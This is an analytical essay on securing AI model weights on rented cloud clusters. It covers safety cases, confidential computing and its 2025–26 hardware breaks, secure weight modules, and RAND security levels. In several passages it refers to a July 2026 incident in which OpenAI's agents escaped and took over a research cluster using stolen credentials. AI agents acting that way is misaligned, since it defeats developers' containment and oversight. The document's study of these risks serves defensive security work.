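Every security argument relies on some component that the people making it have not checked. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* showed that a compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run, could secretly add a back door to other programs and to new copies of itself, and that reading the source code would not reveal it. A developer that left the cloud would still depend on chipmakers, firmware, builders and its own staff, so a cluster's dependence on its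 provider is not by itself an objection to using one.

The developer's own data centre could easily be less secure than a cloud provider's. Hyperscalers have large security teams and years of experience defending against capable states, and AWS redesigned its machines so that its own engineers can't log in to the hosts. A developer running its first data centre has none of that experience. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a cluster that OpenAI itself had configured, apparently without breaking the cloud provider's isolation.

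On the other hand, a hyperscaler is a more attractive target than a developer with its own building, because one break-in could expose thousands of customers. It also has many more employees and a more complicated control plane. A developer with its own building doesn't have to worry that a provider's leaders will decide to take its weights.

A developer can also inspect its own data centre, which could matter more than whether it or the provider starts out safer. Suppose the hyperscaler has a 3% chance of being compromised, and the developer's evidence would reveal only 10% of compromises there. A clean result lowers the risk to 2.7%. If the developer's own data centre has an 8% chance of being compromised, but an inspection with full access would catch 90% of compromises, a clean result lowers the risk to 0.9%. The developer's data centre is then the safer choice despite starting out less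 secure, provided the inspection is that good. OpenAI had full access to its own logs in July 2026 and still took days to recognise the original escape, so 90% is optimistic.

A hyperscaler such as Amazon may be better at security than the developer, which is often a good reason to rent from one. But the weights can still be at risk through Amazon, so the developer's security claim still depends on Amazon not being compromised. A developer that relies on this comparison should say so and give its estimate of the remaining risk.

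### Safety cases and withheld evidence

A safety case is a natural place to record this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. For a model on rented machines, that setting includes the provider.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, offers guidelines for such arguments. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that rigorous arguments are harder to make about AI than about aircraft or nuclear power, because new complexity appears at each level of capability.

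*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language summary by 卜, gives the details. The document must cover the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of what it does. Containment includes both the sandbox and the research infrastructure that hosts it, and requires several layers of protection and continual attacks by testers. Another member of the team then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the team training the model must respond. The research, safety and science leaders who review the case can each veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is valid.

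The cloud provider doesn't appear in 卜's summary. "Research infrastructure" could include it, since OpenAI rents much of its infrastructure, but a team could also follow the guidelines by hardening its own part and assuming the provider's part is secure. The dissenting report seems the most likely place for someone to object.

One of the rules requires OpenAI to have a plan ready to pause all affected training immediately when someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. If a safety case listed the security of the provider's hypervisor as a premise, each of the three KVM escapes disclosed in 2026 could have stopped training until the developer knew whether its machines were affected. Leaving the provider out of the safety case avoids that disruption, which gives developers a bad reason to do so.

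OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November 18 the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release.

A developer could list the assumption that its cloud providers are not compromised among the load-bearing claims in its risk report. These are the claims that have to stay true for the report's conclusion to apply to later models. If the list named each provider that holds the weights, a reviewer would know what evidence to ask for. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 included a list of load-bearing claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommended adding the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because the other company's safeguards might be weaker.

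METR's October 2026 review of a later Anthropic report covered the risk that Anthropic's models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developer didn't intend. It didn't test any cloud provider. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on the company's internal report from August. The published version of that report has a short passage on weight security in an appendix, but reviewers who see only the developer's document can't independently check what happens inside Amazon's or Google's systems.

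Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

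Withheld evidence is not always unfavorable. In the sabotage review, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and found that they had little influence on its conclusions. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. Some answers reassured METR, but others raised concerns. For example, METR learned that one experiment had methodological problems, and became slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in the rest. By contrast, METR's November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping its competitors.

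A member of the public who reads a redacted security report can't tell whether the missing parts are reassuring, alarming or irrelevant. Companies have good reasons to withhold them, since a full description of a cluster's egress limits and alarms would help a thief. The best substitute for full publication is a reviewer who has read everything and is allowed to disclose how much the hidden parts mattered. In November, METR was allowed to disclose this and did so.

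Even this kind of review would need a second company's cooperation to check the provider assumption. Anthropic can give METR access to its own reports, logs and staff, but it can't show who used Amazon's control plane last month, because Amazon keeps those records. A reviewer would need access to both companies at once, and the provider would have to accept that an outsider might publish an unfavourable conclusion about a system that all its other customers use too.

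## How far encryption and attested hardware can replace trust in the provider

A developer that can't inspect its cloud provider can try to depend on it less. The main way is confidential computing, which is meant to let the provider run the machines without being able to read the weights on them. If this works, an intruder who took over the provider's systems could switch the cluster off but would find only encrypted data in storage, on the network and in memory.

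### From an encrypted file to a running model

A model can run only on decrypted weights, so confidential computing decrypts them inside a protected environment, a part of the machine whose memory the hardware hides even from the operating system and hypervisor that control it. On AI servers, this environment is usually a whole virtual machine and its accelerators.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a reference design in 2025. In the example cluster, with its 2-terabyte model, it would work like this:

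1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, encrypts the data key with a master key that stays in a key service, and uploads the encrypted files to the provider's storage.
2. The provider starts a protected virtual machine. As the software loads, the hardware computes measurements of it, which are short numbers that change if anyone alters even one character.
3. The virtual machine creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private one in its protected memory.
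4. The processor signs a statement that contains the measurements and the public key. This is the attestation. The accelerators sign statements of their own, showing that their protected mode is on.
5. The key service checks that the signatures lead back to the chipmakers and that the measurements match software the developer has approved.
6. If they do, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the virtual machine's public key and sends it back. The provider's network carries this message, but only the virtual machine can open it.
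7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them over an encrypted link to the accelerators.

The provider can't replace the program undetected with one that copies the weights to a disk, because the measurements would change and the key service wouldn't release the key. However, an attestation only identifies software. It doesn't show whether the software has flaws, where the machine is, or who can physically open it.

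The design also covers a model only while it answers requests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave out training and warn that an insecure backup can defeat the whole design. If the developer trained the model on ordinary rented machines, readable weights were on the provider's hardware for weeks or months before the design took effect.

### What the developer still has to trust

Confidential computing removes the host operating system, the hypervisor and the provider's administrators from the trusted computing base, at least for the secrecy of the weights. These remain:

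- The makers of the processors and accelerators, whose chips must isolate memory as described. Anyone who steals a chipmaker's signing keys can make a fake machine look genuine.
- The firmware inside those chips, which sets up the isolation and takes part in the measurements.
- The attestation service, which checks signatures and has to know which keys and firmware versions are no longer safe.
- Whoever runs the key service.
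- The developer's own code, which has to read the weights to do its job and can leak them if it has a flaw.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* similarly relies on the operator to keep the machines running, but not to handle readable weights, keys or memory. The design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator, flawed software inside the protected environment, physical attacks or side channels (indirect leaks through things like timing). Research designs often make similar exclusions. *PAL*M* (2026), a method for proving facts about how someone trained or ran a model, assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware is trustworthy and excludes attackers who tap the memory or swap the accelerators.

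If the provider compiles the developer's program, the developer can't be sure that nobody added a function that leaks weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest reproducible builds, in which the developer and the provider each compile the same source code and compare the results. The developer also has to remove old versions from the approved list. Otherwise, an attacker could start a retired version with a known flaw, and the key service would give it the key.

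Confidential computing doesn't protect the weights from someone with the developer's authority. The agents that took over an OpenAI research cluster in July 2026 used stolen OpenAI credentials. If such credentials allow changes to the list of approved programs, an attacker can add a program that copies the weights, and that program will pass attestation without any forgery.

Some cloud providers design their own chips. Anthropic runs Claude partly on accelerators that Amazon and Google designed. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Google also runs Gemini models in protected environments built on its own accelerators. On such machines, the provider's own hardware and signature are supposed to protect the weights from the provider. They may well stop a dishonest engineer or an intruder who can't reach the signing keys. They give much weaker assurance against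 a decision by the company's leaders to take the weights, because the leaders control the teams that design the chips and sign for them. The same applies to Amazon's Nitro System.

### Why the provider shouldn't run the key service

The provider's own key service is the most convenient place for the master key, since it often has built-in support for checking attestations. But keeping the key there can make the rest of the design pointless, because an intruder in the control plane can edit the key policy and then decrypt a copy of the weights somewhere else, without breaching the protected memory.

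Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a version of this attack that uses a developer's stolen administrator account. A compromise of the whole provider or a government order to use the key would have the same result. They conclude that the assurance fails wherever someone other than the developer controls the key service and only software rules restrain them.

The developer can instead run the key service on its own machine, so that nobody at the provider can edit the policy. The developer must then protect the keys, secure a connection over an outside network and check attestations correctly. All three are hard to engineer, and a mistake in checking attestations could release the key to a fake machine.

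The developer could also rent the machine that holds the key from a different cloud provider. As long as the protected hardware works, a thief would then have to compromise both providers, the first for the encrypted weights and the second for the key. If each had an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of both being compromised would be 0.04%. This is one of the few ways that adding a second provider lowers the risk instead of raising it.

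A third option is to run the key service inside the protected environment, so that the master key never leaves it. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. But some protected environments have no permanent storage, so the key exists only in memory and at least one machine must always be running to preserve it.

Wherever the key service runs, the developer can keep it disconnected except when a machine needs to load the model. Once loaded, the weights stay in the accelerators' memory, so the service might need to be connected only a few times a week. The developer can also count the keys the service releases. If the service released eleven keys but the developer started only ten machines, something has gone wrong.

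### Accelerators, the links between them and the loss of speed

NVIDIA's data-centre accelerators have had a protected mode since the H100. The processor can extend its protection to an accelerator without this mode if the hardware or hypervisor lets only the protected virtual machine use that accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight", because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

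Two papers disagree on whether NVIDIA's protected mode encrypts the weights in an accelerator's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes them as encrypted. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says the accelerator controls who may read this memory but stores the weights unencrypted, because encrypting them would slow every calculation. *CloakLM* cites a technical study of NVIDIA's system on this point, while the benchmarking paper assumes the security works and measures only its effect on performance. A developer should therefore plan for the weights being readable. Tapping this memory is probably much harder than tapping a server's ordinary memory, because it sits in the same package as the accelerator chip.

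A large model also has to be split across accelerators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's 2025 design does not cover the links between accelerators. NVIDIA's current Blackwell generation encrypts these links within a group of connected accelerators, but not the ordinary network beyond the group.

The example model's 2 terabytes of weights don't fit in the memory of a server with eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators. Each accelerator has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, for a total of 1,464 gigabytes. The developer can spread the model over two servers, round the weights to one byte each, or rent a rack-sized system in which all the accelerators belong to one protected group. With two servers, mainly intermediate results cross the network while the model is answering requests, but in training, machines often exchange the weights themselves.

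The protected mode also stops network cards from exchanging data directly with the accelerators. The data has to go through the processor, which encrypts it and slows the transfer. Asad and Grunseid expect that a new standard for attaching devices will remove this extra step, but their system didn't yet support it.

Within one server, the cost is now low. Asad and Grunseid compared runs with the protection on and off, using the same server with eight B200s:

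| Task | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on 4 accelerators, tuned software, long answers | 1.5% fewer tokens per second |
| The same on 8 accelerators | About 3% fewer |
| The same on 8 accelerators, but with answers of only 256 tokens | 14% fewer |
| Answering requests on 1 accelerator with standard software | 35–39% fewer |
| Training on 8 accelerators | 10–13% more time |
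| Training on 8 accelerators with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time |

A service that needs 1,000 accelerators would need about 30 more at a 3% performance loss, but nearly 600 more at 37%. A 90-day training run would take 99 to 102 days with the usual training slowdown. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of technology, so they have a reason to prefer low numbers. But they also published the unfavorable results and traced each slowdown to a particular encrypted link. Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies that put the overhead at 10–20%.

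Speed may therefore no longer be the main obstacle to confidential computing. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders in industry and government for *AI Security Priorities* and found that confidential computing ranked fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it to the machines that answer customers' requests, but Gekker and colleagues write that the gap between demonstrations and everyday use is still substantial. Developers have to manage keys for large numbers of machines and respond to break-ins without being able to look inside the protected environment. NVIDIA's protected mode also switches off some tools engineers use to find out why a model is slow.

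### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, two research teams broke the memory protection on Intel and AMD processors with cheap devices that fit between a server's processor and its memory. One team, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, published Battering RAM. The other, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, published WireTap and then TEE.fail, which worked on newer machines. Others had earlier estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

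| Attack | Type of memory | What it gave the attacker | Cost of the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4, the older standard | The ability to read and change memory that Intel's SGX protects; it also worked against AMD | Under €50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Keys with which Intel processors sign attestations | At most about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer standard | Attestation keys from newer Intel processors; signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD | Under $1,000 |

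All three attacks require someone to open the server. TEE.fail also requires control of the host's operating system kernel (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). According to KU Leuven, Battering RAM requires only limited access to the motherboard, which an attacker might get through maintenance staff or government surveillance, and it leaves no trace.

Of these attacks, TEE.fail is the most relevant to AI. It broke Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines and is one of the technologies developers combine with NVIDIA's accelerators. Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from machines that Intel's checks rated fully up to date, and could then sign false attestations for programs running without protection.

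They passed NVIDIA's check while running AI workloads without protection, by presenting an attestation from an accelerator in a different computer as their own. This didn't require breaking NVIDIA's accelerators. *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads on many machines, explains that the whole check depends on the processor, including the part that covers the accelerator. Once the processor's attestation can't be trusted, neither can the claim that the accelerator belongs to the same machine.

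None of these experiments copied a large model's weights. But a thief who has the encrypted weights and can forge attestations may not need to read the weights out of a running machine, because a forged attestation could cause the developer's key service to release the decryption key.

### The manufacturers' answer and its cost to a tenant

Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was not designed to stop attacks with such devices, and that it did not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept that position after the later TEE.fail attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same answer and said that AMD planned no fixes. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded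 physical attacks.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a bank that rents machines from a hyperscaler and worries mainly about other tenants and outside hackers. Confidential computing blocks their software attacks, and the hyperscaler's guards and locked cages keep them away from the motherboard. The bank is fairly safe as long as it trusts the hyperscaler.

Manufacturers exclude TEE.fail from the attacks their hardware is meant to stop, but a developer who suspects the provider itself can't ignore it. The attack needs both physical access and control of the host's operating system, which outsiders rarely have together. A single technician usually doesn't control the operating system, and a single administrator usually lacks physical access. The provider as a company has both, and so would a government that could give it orders.

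An attacker could get around the data centre's physical security by buying a genuine server, extracting its attestation key at home, and using that key against a cluster whose own machines nobody has touched. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the key service should check where a machine is, or accept only processors on a list of those known to be in secure buildings. Intel points out that machine owners can identify which machines they control, and advises customers to find out how well the machines are physically protected.

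The example cluster's key service could hold such a list of processors, which would defeat the server bought for use at home. But if the provider supplies the list, the developer is again trusting the provider, though for less than before. A developer that rents a whole building could instead record the processors itself when they arrive and seal the servers.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) offers a more organised version, in which an organisation vouches for the machines it physically controls. This helps when the organisation is honest and the attacker is someone else.

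The weakness is in the server processors, which always encrypt the same data at the same memory location in the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Intel's older protection for personal computers varied the encryption but could handle only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up that variation so that servers could protect up to a terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't repair existing processors with a software update. A separate mode on its newer chips gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which trick the processor about where data is stored.

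The manufacturers can respond to attacks that their threat models exclude. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* records that AMD released protection against a different physical attack in December 2025, even though that attack was outside its threat model. After a bot built for TEE.fail issued fake attestations, Intel updated its list of withdrawn certificates. A key service that still uses an old copy of the list would continue to accept the fake attestations.

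### Newer attacks that need no access to the building

The threat models do cover software attacks by a hostile host, but in 2026 researchers found several failures there too. The Fabricked attack used the motherboard's start-up firmware to let a malicious cloud host read the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines and forge attestation reports. Cloud providers control that firmware, and AMD's threat model explicitly treats it as untrusted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, so AMD couldn't dismiss the attack as out of scope.

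*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The researchers searched outdated firmware for exploitable flaws, including one that AMD had disclosed in 2021. An attacker with that secret could presumably sign a false claim to be running the newest firmware, so checking the reported version wouldn't help. Milan is an older generation, and a developer can refuse to run on it.

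TDXRay, a side channel published in April, lets a hostile host infer data from one of Intel's protected virtual machines by watching how the machine uses shared parts of the processor. Developers can prevent this by writing the software inside the virtual machine more carefully, according to Intel's *TDXRay* (2026). AMD considers such techniques known and outside its threat model. Such a leak probably endangers a short key more than terabytes of weights, which spend most of their time in the accelerators.

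All three methods let a hostile host get something out of protected hardware without opening a server. Mior and Skyfall, the attacks on AMD that The Hacker News reported in November 2026, also let a hostile host take data from protected virtual machines. This is a bad record for a technology meant mainly to withstand a hostile host. However, each of these attacks takes much more skill than reading the memory of an ordinary virtual machine, and manufacturers can fix some of them. Confidential computing makes theft harder and rarer, but developers shouldn't treat the risk as zero.

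### Secure weight modules

Today's protected environments depend on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights if it failed. Gekker and colleagues propose a device that would depend on far fewer. This secure weight module would store the weights and do all the calculations inside a single tamper-resistant case. It would accept requests and return answers, but it would have no command for reading the weights. It would also have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, and this simpler design might let engineers prove mathematically that parts of it are secure.

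Banks and certificate authorities already keep encryption keys in similar devices, which sign documents with a key but never reveal it. Holding a large model is much harder, because the case has to contain something close to a full AI accelerator. Gekker and colleagues suggest a chip that can only run models, with the weights in a separate store that the device writes once. If someone tried to open the case, sensors would detect it and the device would erase its secrets.

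No such module exists yet. The existing standard for tamper resistance wasn't designed for attacks by the most capable states, and leading firms estimate that protection against them would take 18 months to 4 years to develop. The complete module is probably several years from production. Gekker and colleagues' target is for it to slow models down by less than 10%.

Even a perfect protective case must let the model's answers out. With enough of them, an attacker can train another model to imitate the one inside, a technique called distillation. Cryptographers spent decades showing that a device can sign documents without leaking its secret key, and Gekker and colleagues write that no comparable work exists for AI models. The attacker would get an imitation rather than the weights and would need a great many answers, so limiting users' requests would help.

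The module also wouldn't protect weights before they were loaded into it. A chip that can only run models can't train them, so the training cluster would still need other protection. Someone would have to manage the keys that prove a module is genuine. If the provider made the modules and held those keys, it could pass off an ordinary machine as a module, and the developer would send the weights to that machine.

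### Hiding the weights in memory

CloakLM (Jain et al.) is a cheaper, software-based approach that works on existing machines. AI software normally stores weights in large, orderly blocks, so a thief who copies an accelerator's raw memory can work out which numbers belong to which part of the model. CloakLM shuffles the layers as they load, scatters the pieces across the memory and can keep moving them while the model runs. It also fills the link between the processor and the accelerator with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying data through it.

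Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against a known method for copying an accelerator's memory. Without CloakLM, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours, but with it they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. CloakLM's extra traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes. The model answered requests as fast as before, but loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, which could add up to 37 minutes for the example model.

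The test may make CloakLM look stronger than it is. A 64-megabyte model fills 32 blocks of 2 megabytes, which can be arranged in 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders. That is far too many to try, but a thief might instead find statistical signs that two blocks are neighbours and use them to work out the order. The copied weights aren't encrypted, so the thief can work on them for years after the theft. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that determined attackers may get around CloakLM, and describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy".

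CloakLM also assumes that the host operating system, the hypervisor and the firmware of the machines running the model are not compromised. Someone who controls them can look up where each piece is. That makes CloakLM nearly useless against a compromised control plane, though it may help against a technician with a probe or an attacker on a neighbouring machine. Jain and colleagues suggest combining it with confidential computing, where it could make up for the weights being readable in the accelerators' memory.

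### How each approach copes with the five kinds of compromise

The table assumes that the developer runs its own key service, and that someone other than the provider makes the secure weight modules.

| What has gone wrong at the provider | Confidential computing | Secure weight module, once it exists | CloakLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw lets one tenant reach another | Strong, unless the flaw is in the protected hardware | Strong | Some help against tenants on other machines; none if the hypervisor is broken |
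| An outsider gets into the identity system or control plane | Strong against theft, but the intruder can shut the cluster down | Strong against theft | Almost none |
| An employee abuses access | Strong against an administrator, weaker against one who works with a technician | Strong, if the case resists tampering | Some help against a technician |
| The company's leaders or a government want the weights | Weak, because they can combine software and physical access | Possibly strong, since this is what its designers have in mind | None |
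| Someone has tampered with hardware or firmware | Good if the altered part sees only encrypted data; none if it is the processor or accelerator | Fewer parts to check, but no help if the module itself is altered | Some help against an added probe; none against altered firmware |

This example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on who runs the key service. As before, the provider has a 5% chance of being compromised, and 2 percentage points of this come from flaws in the isolation between tenants. The first column below shows one way to divide the other 3 points. The example assumes that confidential computing stops 90% of thefts through flaws between tenants, 90% of those by intruders, 50% of those by employees, 10% of those by leaders or governments, and 30% of those through altered hardware. It also assumes that if the provider runs the key service, intruders, employees and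 leaders can all take the key.

| Kind of compromise | Risk with no protection | Developer runs the key service | Provider runs the key service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws between tenants | 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Intruders | 1.5% | 0.15% | 1.5% |
| Employees | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Leaders and governments | 0.4% | 0.36% | 0.4% |
| Altered hardware | 0.3% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| Total | 5% | 1.3% | 3.1% |

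Confidential computing cuts the total risk by almost three-quarters if the developer runs the key service, but by only about 40% if the provider does. When the developer runs it, employees, leaders and altered hardware account for nearly three-quarters of the remaining risk, up from 30% of the original risk. A developer that already runs its own key service would therefore gain more from controlling who can open the servers than from adding another layer of software.

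## How security standards and company frameworks treat the provider

Before a developer can claim that its cluster is secure, it has to decide which attackers its security should stop. A threat model describes those attackers and their abilities. A developer that rents its cluster can treat the cloud provider in four ways in its threat model, and each requires different evidence.

| Treatment | What the developer assumes | What it then has to show |
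|---|---|---|
| The provider is an adversary | Anyone at the provider, including its leaders, may try to take the weights | The weights stay secret even if the provider's systems work against the developer |
| The provider's staff are insiders | The company is honest, but an engineer or technician may not be | The provider vets and watches its staff, and nobody can reach the weights alone |
| The provider meets the same standard | The provider is at least as hard to break into as the developer | Evidence about the provider that is as good as the evidence about the developer |
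| The provider is left out | The provider assumption holds | Nothing |

Documents often combine these treatments, for example by listing a dishonest technician as a threat but not the company's leaders. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how companies run language models on rented machines, treats the provider itself as an adversary. The first threat it lists is "Untrusted Infrastructure Operators", who can read a machine's memory and take the weights. The survey recommends confidential computing and calls the protection a guarantee, a claim that is hard to defend after the attacks of 2025 and 2026.

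### RAND's five levels

RAND sorted attackers into five numbered classes by their resources. Each of its security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes roughly what it would take to stop the class with the same number. RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal model weights and asked experts how likely each class was to succeed with each. RAND places a protective measure at the level of the weakest class that could plausibly carry out the attack it prevents.

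RAND counts compromise of a cloud provider among supply-chain attacks. Its examples include Storm-0558's forged authentication tokens and ChaosDB, a weakness in Microsoft's Azure that made it possible to take over customers' accounts remotely. RAND also warns that someone who breaks into a vendor can get a developer's data even if the vendor's network is completely separate from the developer's. RAND's recommendations for the provider depend on the security level.

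| Level | Attackers it should stop | What RAND asks of a cloud provider | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An ordinary guarded data centre | Left out |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | The same, plus a review of each new supplier's security | Mostly left out |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Machines shared with nobody else, and security that matches the developer's | Same standard |
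| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | At least a separate room, confidential computing and hardware limits on outgoing data | Close to an adversary |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, or weights sealed in tamper-proof devices | Close to an adversary |

At the lowest security levels, renting from a cloud provider improves security. RAND writes that organisations gain several protections just by using modern cloud platforms, and that a company investing little in security is better off with existing products than with its own. SL2 does not cover insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. An SL2 claim therefore does not cover theft by a technician in the data hall, whoever employs them.

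SL3 does cover insiders, so its requirements are much stricter. RAND still allows a cloud, but it gives AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for government work, as an example of a suitable network and ordinary AWS as an example of an unsuitable one. The data centre has to be guarded by the developer or a high-end security firm, "as opposed to by the building owner". Hyperscalers often guard their own buildings, which fails this requirement if taken literally. RAND also specifies that "no third-party service has access to the weights", which is hard to reconcile with selling a model through Amazon's Bedrock.

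The most relevant SL3 rule requires the developer to check that any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive material has security "commensurate with that of the organization". At SL3, the developer itself screens everyone with access to the weights every six months and lets at most 20 people copy them. Provider engineers who could change the key policy and copy the files should presumably count towards those 20, though RAND doesn't say so.

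At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. RAND suspects that SL4 is "not feasible with standard service from cloud providers", though a more specialised service might manage it. At this level, even two people working together should not be able to reach the machines without further approval. Confidential computing must also withstand physical attacks, but RAND noted in 2024 that the versions for accelerators did not. Intel and AMD still exclude such attacks from the threats their processors are meant to stop.

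RAND also recommends that a developer at SL4 vet its investors, in case one of them uses its influence to weaken security. For Anthropic, those investors would include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also host its models.

Hardware has to enforce the SL4 egress limit, for instance through cables that can carry only a little data, so that an intruder in the control plane can't lift it. RAND suggests letting out no more than about 5% of the weights' size per year. For the example cluster's 2 terabytes of weights, this is 100 gigabytes a year, or 274 megabytes a day. The cluster's limit of 20 gigabytes a day is 73 times as high. A service whose customers used 15 gigabytes a day would need about 55 times the SL4 limit. A developer with many customers would therefore have to spread them over many separate copies of the model or find another protection.

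The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and badly disruptive to legitimate work. RAND recommends setting the limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, because a thief could compress the model or might need only part of it. Under that assumption, the example cluster's limit gains the developer ten days rather than 100.

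### Where an unexamined assumption stops fitting the level

A developer can claim SL1 or SL2 without looking closely at its cloud provider, because RAND accepts a standard cloud at those levels. A developer that claims SL3 or higher contradicts itself if it assumes, without checking, that the provider isn't compromised. It would be claiming to stop insiders while ignoring those who work for the provider, and it would have skipped the supplier check that these levels require.

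SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. If the provider's control plane can switch off both, they don't meet this definition. RAND asks for four such layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. A developer could count only the layers that an operator at the provider can't disable.

It is less clear how much examination is enough for SL3. A SOC 2 report helps, but RAND expects an SL3 developer to give elite testers its designs, its code and an employee's login. To produce equally good evidence about itself, a provider would have to give testers an operator's account. Few tenants can demand this. A developer that can't get such evidence could still claim SL3 for the parts it controls and state separately what it knows about the provider.

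At SL4, even a well-examined assumption that the provider is not compromised is not enough, because RAND wants protections that would survive a failure of the provider's software. The number of attempts is a good reason for this, since RAND defines attackers at this level partly by their ability to run such operations more than 100 times a year. As an invented example, if ten of those operations targeted one hyperscaler each year and each had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be nearly 10% a year. A provider that repels almost every attack could therefore still not be reliable enough to support an SL4 claim.

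RAND's lists aren't a formal standard, and a developer could reach the same security level by other means. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A developer that agrees with the first group could justify using a standard cloud at SL4, but it would have to argue for that view openly.

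The levels also barely cover governments acting within their own borders. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret, and warns that protection is much harder in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. It does list access that an organisation's leaders knowingly approve, such as a court-authorised FBI wiretap tool. But a developer that met every SL5 requirement would still need a separate way to handle a court order served on its provider.

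### The SL5 Standard

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what developers would have to start building now to reach it by 2028 or 2029. It is a first draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. The standard is meant to defend against an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to a billion dollars.

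In this design, all the sensitive machines are on a network with no outside connections. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and every machine that needs to read them. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. AI-generated experiments run in confined machines elsewhere on the network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed.

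Thiergart and colleagues do not set an exact limit, because it depends on the size of the model. They suggest ways to work within a low limit, such as having the enclave delete the model's written-out reasoning and send only its final answer.

The public can't reach any part of the network, so the design suits training and internal research. Thiergart and colleagues expect these uses to become more valuable than selling access once AI can do most AI research. A developer that also sold the same model to customers would need a different protected system for the public copy, and a thief would presumably try that system first. For public copies, RAND proposes sealing the weights in tamper-proof devices, which don't exist yet.

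### What the standard demands of whoever runs the building

The SL5 Standard treats the host machine as a possible adversary. It requires accelerators to protect the model weights "even when the host system is compromised" and to be able to block the host from accessing their memory. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell generation does not meet this requirement because its protection depends on the server's processor. They also want protection, which current accelerators don't provide, against an attacker who combines several permitted operations to cause a leak.

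The people in the building count as potential insiders:

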